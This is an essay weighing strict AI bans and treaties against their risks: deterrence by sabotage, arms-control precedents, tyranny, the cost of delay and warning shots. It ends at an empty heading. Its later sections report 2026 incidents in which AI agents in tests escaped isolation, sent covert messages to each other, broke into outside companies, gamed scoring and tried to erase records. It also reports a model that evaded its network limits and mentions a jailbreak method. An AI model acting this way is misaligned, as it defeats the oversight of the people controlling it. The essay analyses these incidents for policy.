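The case for bombing a data centre depends heavily on which country it is in. Suppose that bombing one in North Korea had a 5 percent chance of provoking a nuclear attack that killed 10 million people. The expected death toll would be 500,000. Since extinction would kill 8.3 billion, the strike would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.006 percentage points. If the data centre was instead in China or the United States, and bombing it had a 10 percent chance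 of starting a war that killed a billion people, the strike would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 1.2 percentage points, 200 times as much. The assumed probabilities and death tolls are guesses. It is even harder to estimate how much a single data centre adds to the danger, and a government that overestimated this could start a war needlessly.

Past strikes on nuclear sites have had different results. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor is known to have rebuilt it. Israel also destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq responded by expanding a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A strike on a data centre could similarly leave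 copies of a model's weights on a hard drive elsewhere, but it would destroy the chips, and under strict export controls the country might not be able to replace them.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Threats could restrain the superpowers even without an agreement, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, or that might escape control, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks, then attacking power stations or cooling systems, and finally bombing the data centres. Because every country would expect this, none would make the attempt. To keep the arrangement stable,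 Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the order of escalation clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to prevent false alarms.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate. But MAIM requires a country to attack first, based on what it believes a rival's computers are about to produce. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that radar can detect missiles, whereas the evidence of an AI emergency would come from a panel of experts, who are notorious for disagreeing. A government might act too late if it waited for certainty, but acting sooner would risk bombing a data centre that was only serving customers.

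The lower steps of the ladder partly answer this objection, because a government doesn't need certainty to spy on a project or disrupt it with malware, and it can learn more before deciding whether to go further. Nuclear powers have also lived with vague red lines for decades. But when sabotage fails, the target learns to protect itself better, for example by spreading its chips among buried sites, and each improvement pushes the attacker toward more violent methods.

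Hendrycks and colleagues thought in 2025 that MAIM already described the situation of the AI superpowers. The events of 2026 don't fit that claim well. American executives openly aim for superintelligence, yet Xi declined to call for a slowdown and agreed to a hotline. If he had thought he might soon have to bomb American data centers, he would probably have asked for more. MAIM may still take effect if Beijing becomes convinced that the United States is about to pull decisively ahead.

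Plan A includes a similar threat within its agreement. China would put data centres in Canada and the United States would put some in Mongolia, where each could easily destroy the other's. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. The threat should discourage both governments from leaving the agreement, because a government that left could lose the chips it needed for a race. Friedman doubts that Canada and Mongolia would accept the role. He also warns that nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike, whereas exposed data centres give each side a reason to seize or destroy the other's first in a crisis. According to the critique, the losses might also be unequal. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain an advantage unrelated to safety by destroying both countries' chips.

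### What earlier agreements achieved

Four arms-control agreements offer the closest comparisons. They differ in how easily a member can leave, how inspectors gain access to a suspicious site, and who punishes a member that cheats.

| Agreement | Notice to leave | Access to a suspicious site | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | Three months | Limited at first; 24 hours' notice or less in countries that accept a later protocol | The UN Security Council decides, and five countries have a veto |
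| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | 90 days | Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice | Loss of membership rights, or referral to the UN |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | None; the United States left by presidential decision | Up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access | Any one participant could bring back UN sanctions |
| New START (2011) | Three months | None; inspectors visited declared bases only | The other side could withdraw |

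The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty was not solely responsible, because American and Soviet allies also relied on their patrons' weapons and came under pressure not to build their own. It offered members help with civilian nuclear power in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons, but Dodge and Hochberg point out that technology and training from Eisenhower's earlier Atoms for Peace programme sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI agreement could offer a safer benefit, because members could let other countries use a permitted model over the internet without giving them its weights or any chips.

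Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, in 2023. Yet no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American airstrikes, hid part of its arsenal and used sarin again in 2017, and even then nobody demanded one. A government that does so accuses another in public, may have to reveal what its spies know, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. New START avoided this problem by giving each side a quota of up to 18 inspections a year, with no reason required. An AI agreement should copy the quota and extend it to undeclared buildings, so that a visit to a suspicious warehouse wouldn't amount to an accusation.

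The Iran deal is the clearest support for Friedman's view that verification can't make an agreement last. It cut Iran's stock of enriched uranium by about 97 percent and lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. The United States left anyway in 2018, because a new president thought the terms were bad, and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later.

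An unrelated dispute undermined New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its inspections worked well until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia then refused to resume them and suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. A crisis over Taiwan could undermine an AI agreement between the United States and China in the same way.

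Dodge and Hochberg draw a bleaker lesson from the Treaty of Versailles, whose other parties knew that Germany was rearming in violation of it but lacked the will to respond. The Iran deal's rule on sanctions was an attempt to solve that problem by letting one participant restore them without any other country being able to veto the decision. Britain, France and Germany did so in September 2025. The same rule could be useful against smaller countries in an AI agreement, but much less so against China or the United States, which other countries can't easily afford to cut off.

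The time a country needs to reach a dangerous capability after leaving the agreement matters even more for AI than it did for Iran. China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could have repeated the training of Grok 4 in about a week. They would have taken about 19 months to reach 4 × 10^28 FLOP, the speculative figure for superintelligence from *AI 2027*, and three times as many chips would take about six months. Three months' notice would give other countries little time to respond. A longer notice period wouldn't help much if a government could ignore it, so the agreement would have to limit what a departing country can do with its chips. Members could scrap some of them, keep others abroad as Plan A suggests, or build chips that stop working unless both superpowers regularly renew their permission. Scrapping nine-tenths of China's chips would lengthen the Grok 4 training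 run from about one week to about ten, but it would also remove nine-tenths of the computing power available for permitted uses.

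## Whether the powers needed would be more dangerous than the AI

An agreement that could restrain both superpowers would give somebody control over most of the world's computing power, and they might never give it up. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj opposes severe limits on chips mainly because of this danger. He rejects the common argument that the only downside of slowing AI down is lost time. The controls would have to be harsh, and almost everybody would depend on computing power, so the people in charge could use the controls to make their rule permanent. He thinks this is especially likely while democracies are weakening. The resulting society might contain so much suffering and so little freedom that extinction would have been better.

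Past dictatorships often ended because soldiers refused to fire on crowds or because the dictator died. Capable AI could remove both weaknesses, since AI police wouldn't desert and AI officials could keep carrying out a dead ruler's wishes. A government that decided who could run AI would have these tools while its opponents had none.

*AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, argues that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also lists a drift toward totalitarianism among the ways a pause could go wrong, although his earlier work on dangerous technology put most weight on policing and global governance.

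Whether the danger of these powers outweighs their benefit depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a ban cut the chance of extinction from 20 to 5 percent but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 5 to 15 percent. The ban would be worthwhile if tyranny were as bad as extinction, but not if it were twice as bad. If the chance of extinction were only 5 percent to begin with, the same increase in the chance of tyranny would make the ban do more harm than good in either case, even if it eliminated the risk of extinction.

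### Comparisons with uranium and medicines

Supporters of chip controls often point out that governments already control uranium, but thedavidsj replies that uranium in bulk has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can make sure it goes only into power stations without knowing anything about who uses the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, so checking whether a chip is doing something dangerous requires looking at what its users are doing. He played a leading role in advising the American government on chip export controls, and he spent months looking for a way to catch the dangerous uses without intruding on the rest. He concluded that there probably isn't one. He still accepts some export controls and rules that make sellers identify their customers.

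The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* treats nuclear arms control as a good model for setting limits and keeping crisis channels open, but not for enforcement, because AI's ingredients come from all over the world economy. That is true of data, algorithms and talent, but much less true of advanced chips, most of which come from a few factories in Taiwan.

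How far chip controls intrude on ordinary users depends on what the law is meant to stop. A very high cap on training affects a few huge sites, and inspectors mainly need to know how much computing each job uses. But once a model is dangerous to run, somebody has to check what people ask it to do. Scher and colleagues accept this and give it as one reason to stop early, before controls on use become necessary. thedavidsj's objection therefore gets stronger the longer governments wait.

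Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares regulating chips with regulating addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. American factories that make these medicines must register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies must do the same, and must also guard their stock and record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read. The rules annoy doctors and patients, but a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, and the rules haven't produced a police state. Plan A's chip rules have a similar structure, and there are fewer chip factories to inspect. Alexander guesses that they would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year.

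His comparison is persuasive about registration and inspections, but it leaves out the software that Plan A's chips would eventually carry, which would let either the United States or China halt them at any time. No drug regulator can switch off a large part of the economy, and threatening to do so would become more useful to an ambitious government as the economy came to rely more on AI.

The comparison also does little to defend a ban on research, which Alexander doesn't discuss. Drug law shows the risks of such a ban. American scientists need a special registration to study drugs in the strictest category, and for about fifty years only one university could legally grow cannabis for their research. Alexander mentions cocaine, whose prohibition led to no-knock raids and helped create drug cartels. A cluster of 100,000 chips is like a Xanax factory in that it is large and has a known owner.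 But a forbidden algorithm is even easier to hide than cocaine, so a government trying to suppress every copy might need informants and searches on a similar scale.

### Whether a race would concentrate power more

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the parts of their proposed agreement that centralise AI infrastructure and track researchers. But they think the present course is far more likely to end in tyranny. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, and hardly anything could stop them from ruling permanently. A halt would give countries time to build institutions that could prevent this.

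This reply is in tension with the rest of their case. They don't expect developers to solve alignment in time, and nobody can rule the world with a superintelligence that doesn't obey. If a race had a 10 percent chance of producing an obedient superintelligence, the chance of a human tyrant using one couldn't be more than 10 percent. A ban would have to carry a lower risk of tyranny than the race to be the better option on this point. Their reply should be more persuasive to readers who expect alignment to succeed.

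This argument applies to bans on research as well as chips, because both delay the day when anyone can command a superintelligence. But it doesn't show that officials would use their powers over researchers well. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they want explicit exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. They also say the restrictions may eventually have to cover other approaches to AI, so a narrow law could become a broad one even if everyone kept their promises.

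Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks Plan A worries too much about companies and too little about the state. He argues that the machinery of government made most of history's horrors possible, and that the plan's checks would catch a country cheating on the deal but not a government abusing its powers. The AI Futures Project answers in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to. A president can also commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls. Plan A's network taps would let other governments and the public see what the American government can see.

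One commenter objected that a president who uses those powers today loses political support, and that the government might lose in court. This is a serious weakness in the AI Futures Project's answer. An unwilling company can resist each time an official demands its records, but if equipment is already connected, officials need only a change in the rules about who may look.

Krier has also warned about the opposite danger. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person at most tasks, could produce either a despotic state with much better surveillance or a feeble one that loses its authority to private groups with powerful AI. A strict law mainly increases the risk of despotism, while a race increases the risk of a feeble state and can also lead to despotism if the government takes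 over the winning company.

### How strict rules could make AI more dangerous

Even a government with good intentions could write rules that increase the risk from AI. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this with four short stories. In one, an outdated law requires a company's safety team to fix a model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos. The manager won't let the team spend more time on abilities that one member finds alarming.

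An agency that approves models by checklist could easily cause this. A cap on computing gives officials fewer chances to make mistakes, but it becomes outdated as training methods improve. Slower development might also help by giving engineers time to use existing safety methods. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog, guesses that foolish mistakes account for nearly half the risk of an unregulated race. Nobody has measured that share. Still, a rule that wastes some of a safety team's time could help if it gave the team much more time overall.

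Bad rules do more damage if nobody can repeal them. Some research bans have been short. Biologists replaced their 1974 moratorium on gene splicing with safety guidelines within about two years, and the American government's 2014 pause in funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous ended in 2017. But *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, by Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, points out that the bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable genes may never end. Supporters of those bans may welcome that, but it means that a ban described as temporary may still last indefinitely.

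In another story, a regulator refuses computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work but approves requests from defence contractors because they fit its forms. Plan A addresses this favouritism by letting anyone buy computing in its research data centres, with the same access as the companies' own staff. Bostrom describes a more dangerous kind, in which an exemption for national security moves AI work from companies to the armed forces, where fewer people can see it. A treaty can apply the same cap to armies, but inspectors would find military sites the hardest to check.

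In the third story, a frightening film leads the United States to ban most AI work. Researchers move to India and Australia, China gains influence, and the United States loses much of its power to persuade other countries to be careful. Between one and four years later the danger returns, and most of the safety research done on weak systems in the meantime turns out to be useless. This is a good argument against a ban in one country, including the Ban ASI Act if no agreement followed it. It is a much weaker argument against a treaty that China also enforces, because researchers who moved would find few chips abroad. Some would still work in secret, and they would probably be less careful than the people who obeyed the law.

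The last story describes a licensing law that drives open-weight models off the market. Everyone has to buy from the biggest AI companies, whose profits double, and three of them end up making more than half of everything America manufactures. A flat cap needs no licences and stops the leaders from training bigger models. But the MIRI draft agreement would let companies keep models larger than any a newcomer could legally train, so the owners of today's best models would face no new competitors. Plan A deals with this better by forcing companies to publish their methods and giving others time to catch up. The AI Futures Project expects this to cut AI companies' profits dramatically compared with a race.

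A collapse of Plan A would also be dangerous because computing power would have kept growing. Forethought calculates that, while the agreement held software back, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A training run that once took all the world's chips 100 days would take all the chips in 2040 about 14 minutes. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting the number of chips as well, but that would leave less computing for alignment research and everything else.

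### What delay would cost

Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. Launching it would then lengthen the average life if the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. If it added only 20 years, the chance of it killing everyone would have to be below about 33 percent.

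This compares launching now with never launching, but few supporters of a ban want it to last forever. A delay can be judged by the number of lives it would lose and save. At the present rate, about 620 million people die in ten years. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a ten-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 7.5 percentage points to save as many of the 8.3 billion people now alive, on average. A 30-year halt would have to lower it by more than 22 points. If the chance of extinction is 5 percent, the survey median, even a ten-year delay that removed the whole danger would lose more lives than it saved. If superintelligence would have prevented only half the deaths, because treatments took time to develop and reach people, these thresholds would halve.

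Bostrom also asks how long developers should wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe falls at a constant rate r. The average person then lives longest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (r + m₀),

where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the chance afterwards. If the risk starts above p, people gain by waiting. If it starts below p, they gain by launching at once.

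The best length of delay depends heavily on m₀, the yearly chance of death. If people have 40 years left on average and their chance of death is constant, m₀ is 2.5 percent. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is then eight months. But only 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, because most people are still far from old age. At that rate the best delay is about eleven years, or slightly less because today's population would age in the meantime. Assuming a constant 2.5 percent therefore greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If the risk fell by only 2 percent a year, however, the formula would give a best delay of zero at either death rate. A ban that made safety research very slow would be hard to justify on this basis.

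In the models in Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and in many of them the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. All of the models count only people who are already alive. Bostrom showed in 2003 that counting future generations could justify a far longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, and in an online discussion of the newer paper he says that he wouldn't endorse the narrower view all things considered. Some people who might benefit from speed also oppose it. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent because he thinks AI could kill him before he reaches 65.

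A ban on superintelligence would hold science back less than one might expect, because it would still allow many specialised tools, such as AlphaFold 2. However, MIRI's limit would block a new model like ESM3.

Estimates of lost income differ enormously. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7 percent over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over the same period. Both estimates concern AI far weaker than superintelligence, and people could keep much of that benefit under the MIRI draft. Plan A's scenario is much richer, with about $1 million a year for each American by 2035 despite its restrictions. Such figures require growth to reach 50 percent a year by 2032, which Krier doubts will happen. A ban would cost very little income if Acemoglu is right about what AI can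 do, but even a few years' delay could cost more than today's entire economy produces if the AI Futures Project is right.

### Safeguards against abuse

Supporters of strict law have proposed several ways to keep its powers from growing or falling into the wrong hands.

| Safeguard | Abuse it would stop | Abuse it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow legal authority | Officials using chip rules to punish a company for its politics | A legislature widening the law after a scare |
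| Control shared among countries | One government secretly exempting itself | Governments agreeing to ignore each other's repression |
| Courts | Illegal searches and arbitrary refusals | Abuse where judges aren't independent |
| Public registers | Hidden favouritism and secret goals trained into models | Abuse that a government commits openly |
| Privacy-preserving checks | Routine reading of people's conversations | A government ordering the protection removed |
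| Expiry dates | Powers that survive because nobody reviews them | Routine renewal |

Narrow authority works best when the law sets a numerical threshold for officials to enforce. A regulator who can act only against training runs above 10^27 FLOP has little power over a newspaper or an opposition party, and much less than one who can ban anything that "could lead to" superintelligence.

If the superpowers share control of the switch in the chips, they have to decide whether either can use it alone. If so, each can stop a dangerous project in the other country, but each can also use the switch for blackmail. Requiring both to agree prevents the blackmail but lets a government that cheats veto its own punishment. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the governments carrying out any such plan would prefer a version that gave them more power. They could agree to drop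 the privacy rules and keep everything else. One of Plan A's writers replied that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would still be much less dangerous than one global dictator. That is true, but it offers little protection to people living under the governments that are not democracies.

One purpose of Plan A's public registers is to give courts evidence. *AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes a public database of everything that enters or leaves a research data centre. Anyone could request code, prompts and records of AI reasoning from an internal database, while model weights and some training data would stay hidden. A judge or a rival scientist could then check a regulator's claim that a company's method was dangerous. A company that trained a model to secretly serve its owner would leave evidence, unless the American and Chinese governments worked together to hide it.

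By the plan's very rough estimate, this openness would let about 67 percent of algorithmic progress leak, compared with 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside sealed sites. It might also lead companies to avoid safety tests whose results could embarrass them. The AI Futures Project accepts these drawbacks because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects.

Public registers protect citizens from secret decisions about AI, but people also need their own conversations with AI kept private. Plan A would allow some use with "zero data retention", meaning the company keeps no record. According to the critique, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run on those terms, while up to 100 billion would run with full records kept and 100 million with something in between. With a model of 100 billion active weights, 100,000 chips could give each person on Earth about 2,000 tokens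 a day, or roughly 1,500 words, which is enough for a short private chat but not for running a business or a political campaign.

Conversations with AI aren't private today. Alexander recalls that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to warn the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada, and the company decided against it. But customers who want privacy can now run an open-weight model on their own computers, and Plan A would stop companies from training new ones. One of its writers said that the plan would still work acceptably if it dropped that ban and allowed far more private use. Those two changes would remove much of the surveillance objection, but the writer expected that without the ban, terrorists would eventually use open-weight models to engineer pandemics.

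Expiry dates force a government to defend its powers in public from time to time, but renewal easily becomes a habit. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year since. Bostrom suggests that an AI ban might last in the same way, because the people who decide are seldom very old or very ill and so gain by waiting, as will their successors. But if the whole ban expired automatically, a deadlocked legislature could start a race by accident. It would be safer to let the most intrusive powers, such as searches of researchers' homes, expire every year or two unless the legislature renewed them, and to keep the cap on training until somebody showed that it was no longer needed.

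## Whether governments learn in time to pass such laws

Yudkowsky's argument depends on governments accepting the danger while they can still prevent it. Many people who share his fears expect governments to be persuaded by a warning shot, an AI incident alarming enough to change policy but small enough to survive. AI models broke into real companies' computers several times in 2026, so there is now some evidence about how people respond.

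### The theory and its critics

The hopeful theory is that people ignore a distant danger until something makes it feel close. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* compares a warning shot to a blood test that found worrying levels of fat in a young person's blood. The patient already knew that one of their habits was unhealthy but changed it only after seeing the results. An AI accident might likewise make the danger feel close to legislators, who now have to weigh the obvious drawbacks of a strict law against a disaster that has never happened.

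Soares used COVID to argue against this theory. In early 2021 he advised campaigners to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. If they couldn't get a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, he reasoned that they wouldn't get one on AI. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, concluded that the campaigners had achieved approximately nothing. The virus ban should have been far easier to get, because few researchers do this work, little money depends on it, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. AI has enormous commercial support, and the case against it is more abstract.

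Several readers thought Soares was generalising from one case. One pointed out that governments took strong action after the September 11 attacks, and took sensible precautions against the Y2K bug, stray Soviet weapons and asteroids without waiting for a disaster. Another doubted that campaigners had tried very hard on pandemics, and a third said activists normally allow six to ten years for a major reform. A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a government that merely matched its best past performance would still fail. That is a good reason to doubt that a warning shot would produce a permanent worldwide ban, but less reason to doubt that an accident could get a first law through one legislature.

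Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason for doubt in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect any disaster that people survived to come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, so people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to create a plague, for example, AI companies might say they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives more reason to hope for a relevant warning. Developers replace their models often, so a model that expected developers to change its goals might try to seize power before it was strong enough to succeed.

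People would still have to agree that the event was a warning, and some might see only a minor bug. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who wrote in 2023 that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw about an event, not something they observe directly.

A 2026 essay, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, lists the conditions an event would have to meet to change policy. It would have to happen early enough, happen suddenly, and shock and surprise people. They would have to blame AI for it and want less AI, and somebody would need to have a policy ready. The essay finds weaknesses in every type of event it examines. After a pandemic, investigators might never prove that AI had helped cause it, and the public might want more AI to develop treatments. A cyberattack that cut off water or fuel would be easier to blame on AI, but people are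 used to cyberattacks, and companies would offer AI as the defence.

### A poisonous medicine and a pandemic

American drug law shows that a disaster can produce a strict law quickly. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison chemically related to antifreeze, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing its safety. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No federal law required a safety test, so officials could prosecute the company only for mislabelling, because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it didn't. A stronger drug bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, President Franklin Roosevelt signed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

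Something similar happened in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten drug regulation was in trouble until newspapers reported in July that thalidomide had deformed thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, and that an American official had kept it off the US market. President John F. Kennedy signed a stronger version in October.

COVID produced no comparable law on dangerous research. The pandemic began in late 2019 and caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*. Scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory accident started it, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of this should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. In August 2025 they wrote that gain-of-function research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world. President Trump had ordered limits on federal funding for this research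 that May, more than five years after the outbreak, but those limits don't bind other governments.

The number of deaths doesn't explain the difference. Chemists soon identified the poison in the elixir, everyone knew which company had sold it, and Congress had been debating a remedy for four years. The origin of COVID, by contrast, remained uncertain, and the argument about it became partisan. An AI disaster is therefore more likely to produce a strict law if investigators can trace it and lawmakers already have a bill.

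### The break-ins of 2026

Investigators had little trouble tracing the year's best-known incident, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including one it never meant to release. The models weren't allowed to use the internet, and copies working on separate tasks weren't supposed to communicate. But they could reach an internal server that supplied software, so they left each other messages there and used flaws in it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained control of several of its computer clusters. They also took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

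The copies were mostly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks the copies discussed. Many copies had already found the answer they needed but kept hacking because they misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test. A few objected and refused to take part. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* adds that some tried to delete or alter records of what they had done. This shows that a company can lose control of a model without knowing it, though it isn't evidence that the models wanted to take over the world.

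OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in. One of its teams saw a model using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related server failure in early July didn't realise what it meant. OpenAI didn't connect its models to the break-in until July 20. It later estimated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. The independent evidence covers less than OpenAI's own account, because OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

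OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It isolated its test computers more thoroughly and extended its monitoring, which used about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitored. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were to pause the activity. But OpenAI didn't slow down for long. It had decided on August 7 that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it released the model on September 3, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

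The new monitoring soon caught another incident. On September 20 a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. In the earlier incident, about eight weeks had passed between the first sighting and a full understanding. OpenAI abandoned the training run and paused its most advanced work until October 1. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* describes the stricter rules under which it restarted. OpenAI had become much better at catching the problem but had not solved it, since the model escaped even though its training already penalised such behaviour.

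Anthropic found similar incidents when it reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests. An outside testing company had set up its network incorrectly, and Claude models reached real systems. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work, froze some training and paused work it considered nonessential. It had disclosed four such incidents by September 9. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

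One of Soares's readers suggested in 2022 that a warning shot might make AI companies slow down without any change in policy. This is roughly what happened, although the reader hoped for a slowdown of a couple of years and OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than a month in total. Another reader mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7 percent chance that some event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. OpenAI's response suggests that the estimate was far too low. Soares's prediction about governments has held up better so far.

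### The order against Claude Fable

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could act quickly without a new law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on June 12 the government used export-control powers to order the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it couldn't otherwise be sure of complying.

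The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed officials had learned that someone could get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic checked a report of the method and said that other public models could do the same thing. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have known more than it revealed. Outsiders couldn't judge the order because the government hadn't published its evidence.

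Officials let selected organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that he could restore the restrictions. Also in June, Trump signed an executive order that invites but does not require companies to give officials up to 30 days with a powerful model before its release to selected partners.

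The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order is the best evidence that the government could stop a dangerous model in an afternoon. But the government was worried about people misusing the model, especially in rival countries, so we can infer little from the order about whether officials accept that a model could escape everyone's control. They also left Anthropic free to train a stronger model. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases but wants Congress to set fair and transparent rules for using it.

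| Event in 2026 | Change in company practice | Change in law |
|---|---|---|
| US order on Claude Fable and Mythos, June | Anthropic accepted new security duties; OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | None; officials used existing powers |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July | Two-week pause, better isolation, wider monitoring | None; members of Congress introduced bills |
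| Anthropic's models enter real systems, disclosed July to September | Engineers moved to security; some training frozen | None |
| OpenAI's model reaches an outside chatbot, September | Second pause; no live internet access during frontier training | None |

Cappelletti reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also signed an executive order in September to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, so the order may be a sign of learning, although Cappelletti also lists it among the proposals of likely presidential candidates.

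The Hugging Face incident was a weak warning shot for the public by the conditions in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*. Nobody doubted that AI was responsible, because OpenAI published some of the models' written reasoning, but there were no deaths and OpenAI's customers lost no service. The incident also gave companies a reason to use more AI, as the essay predicts for cyberattacks. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

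### What lawmakers have proposed

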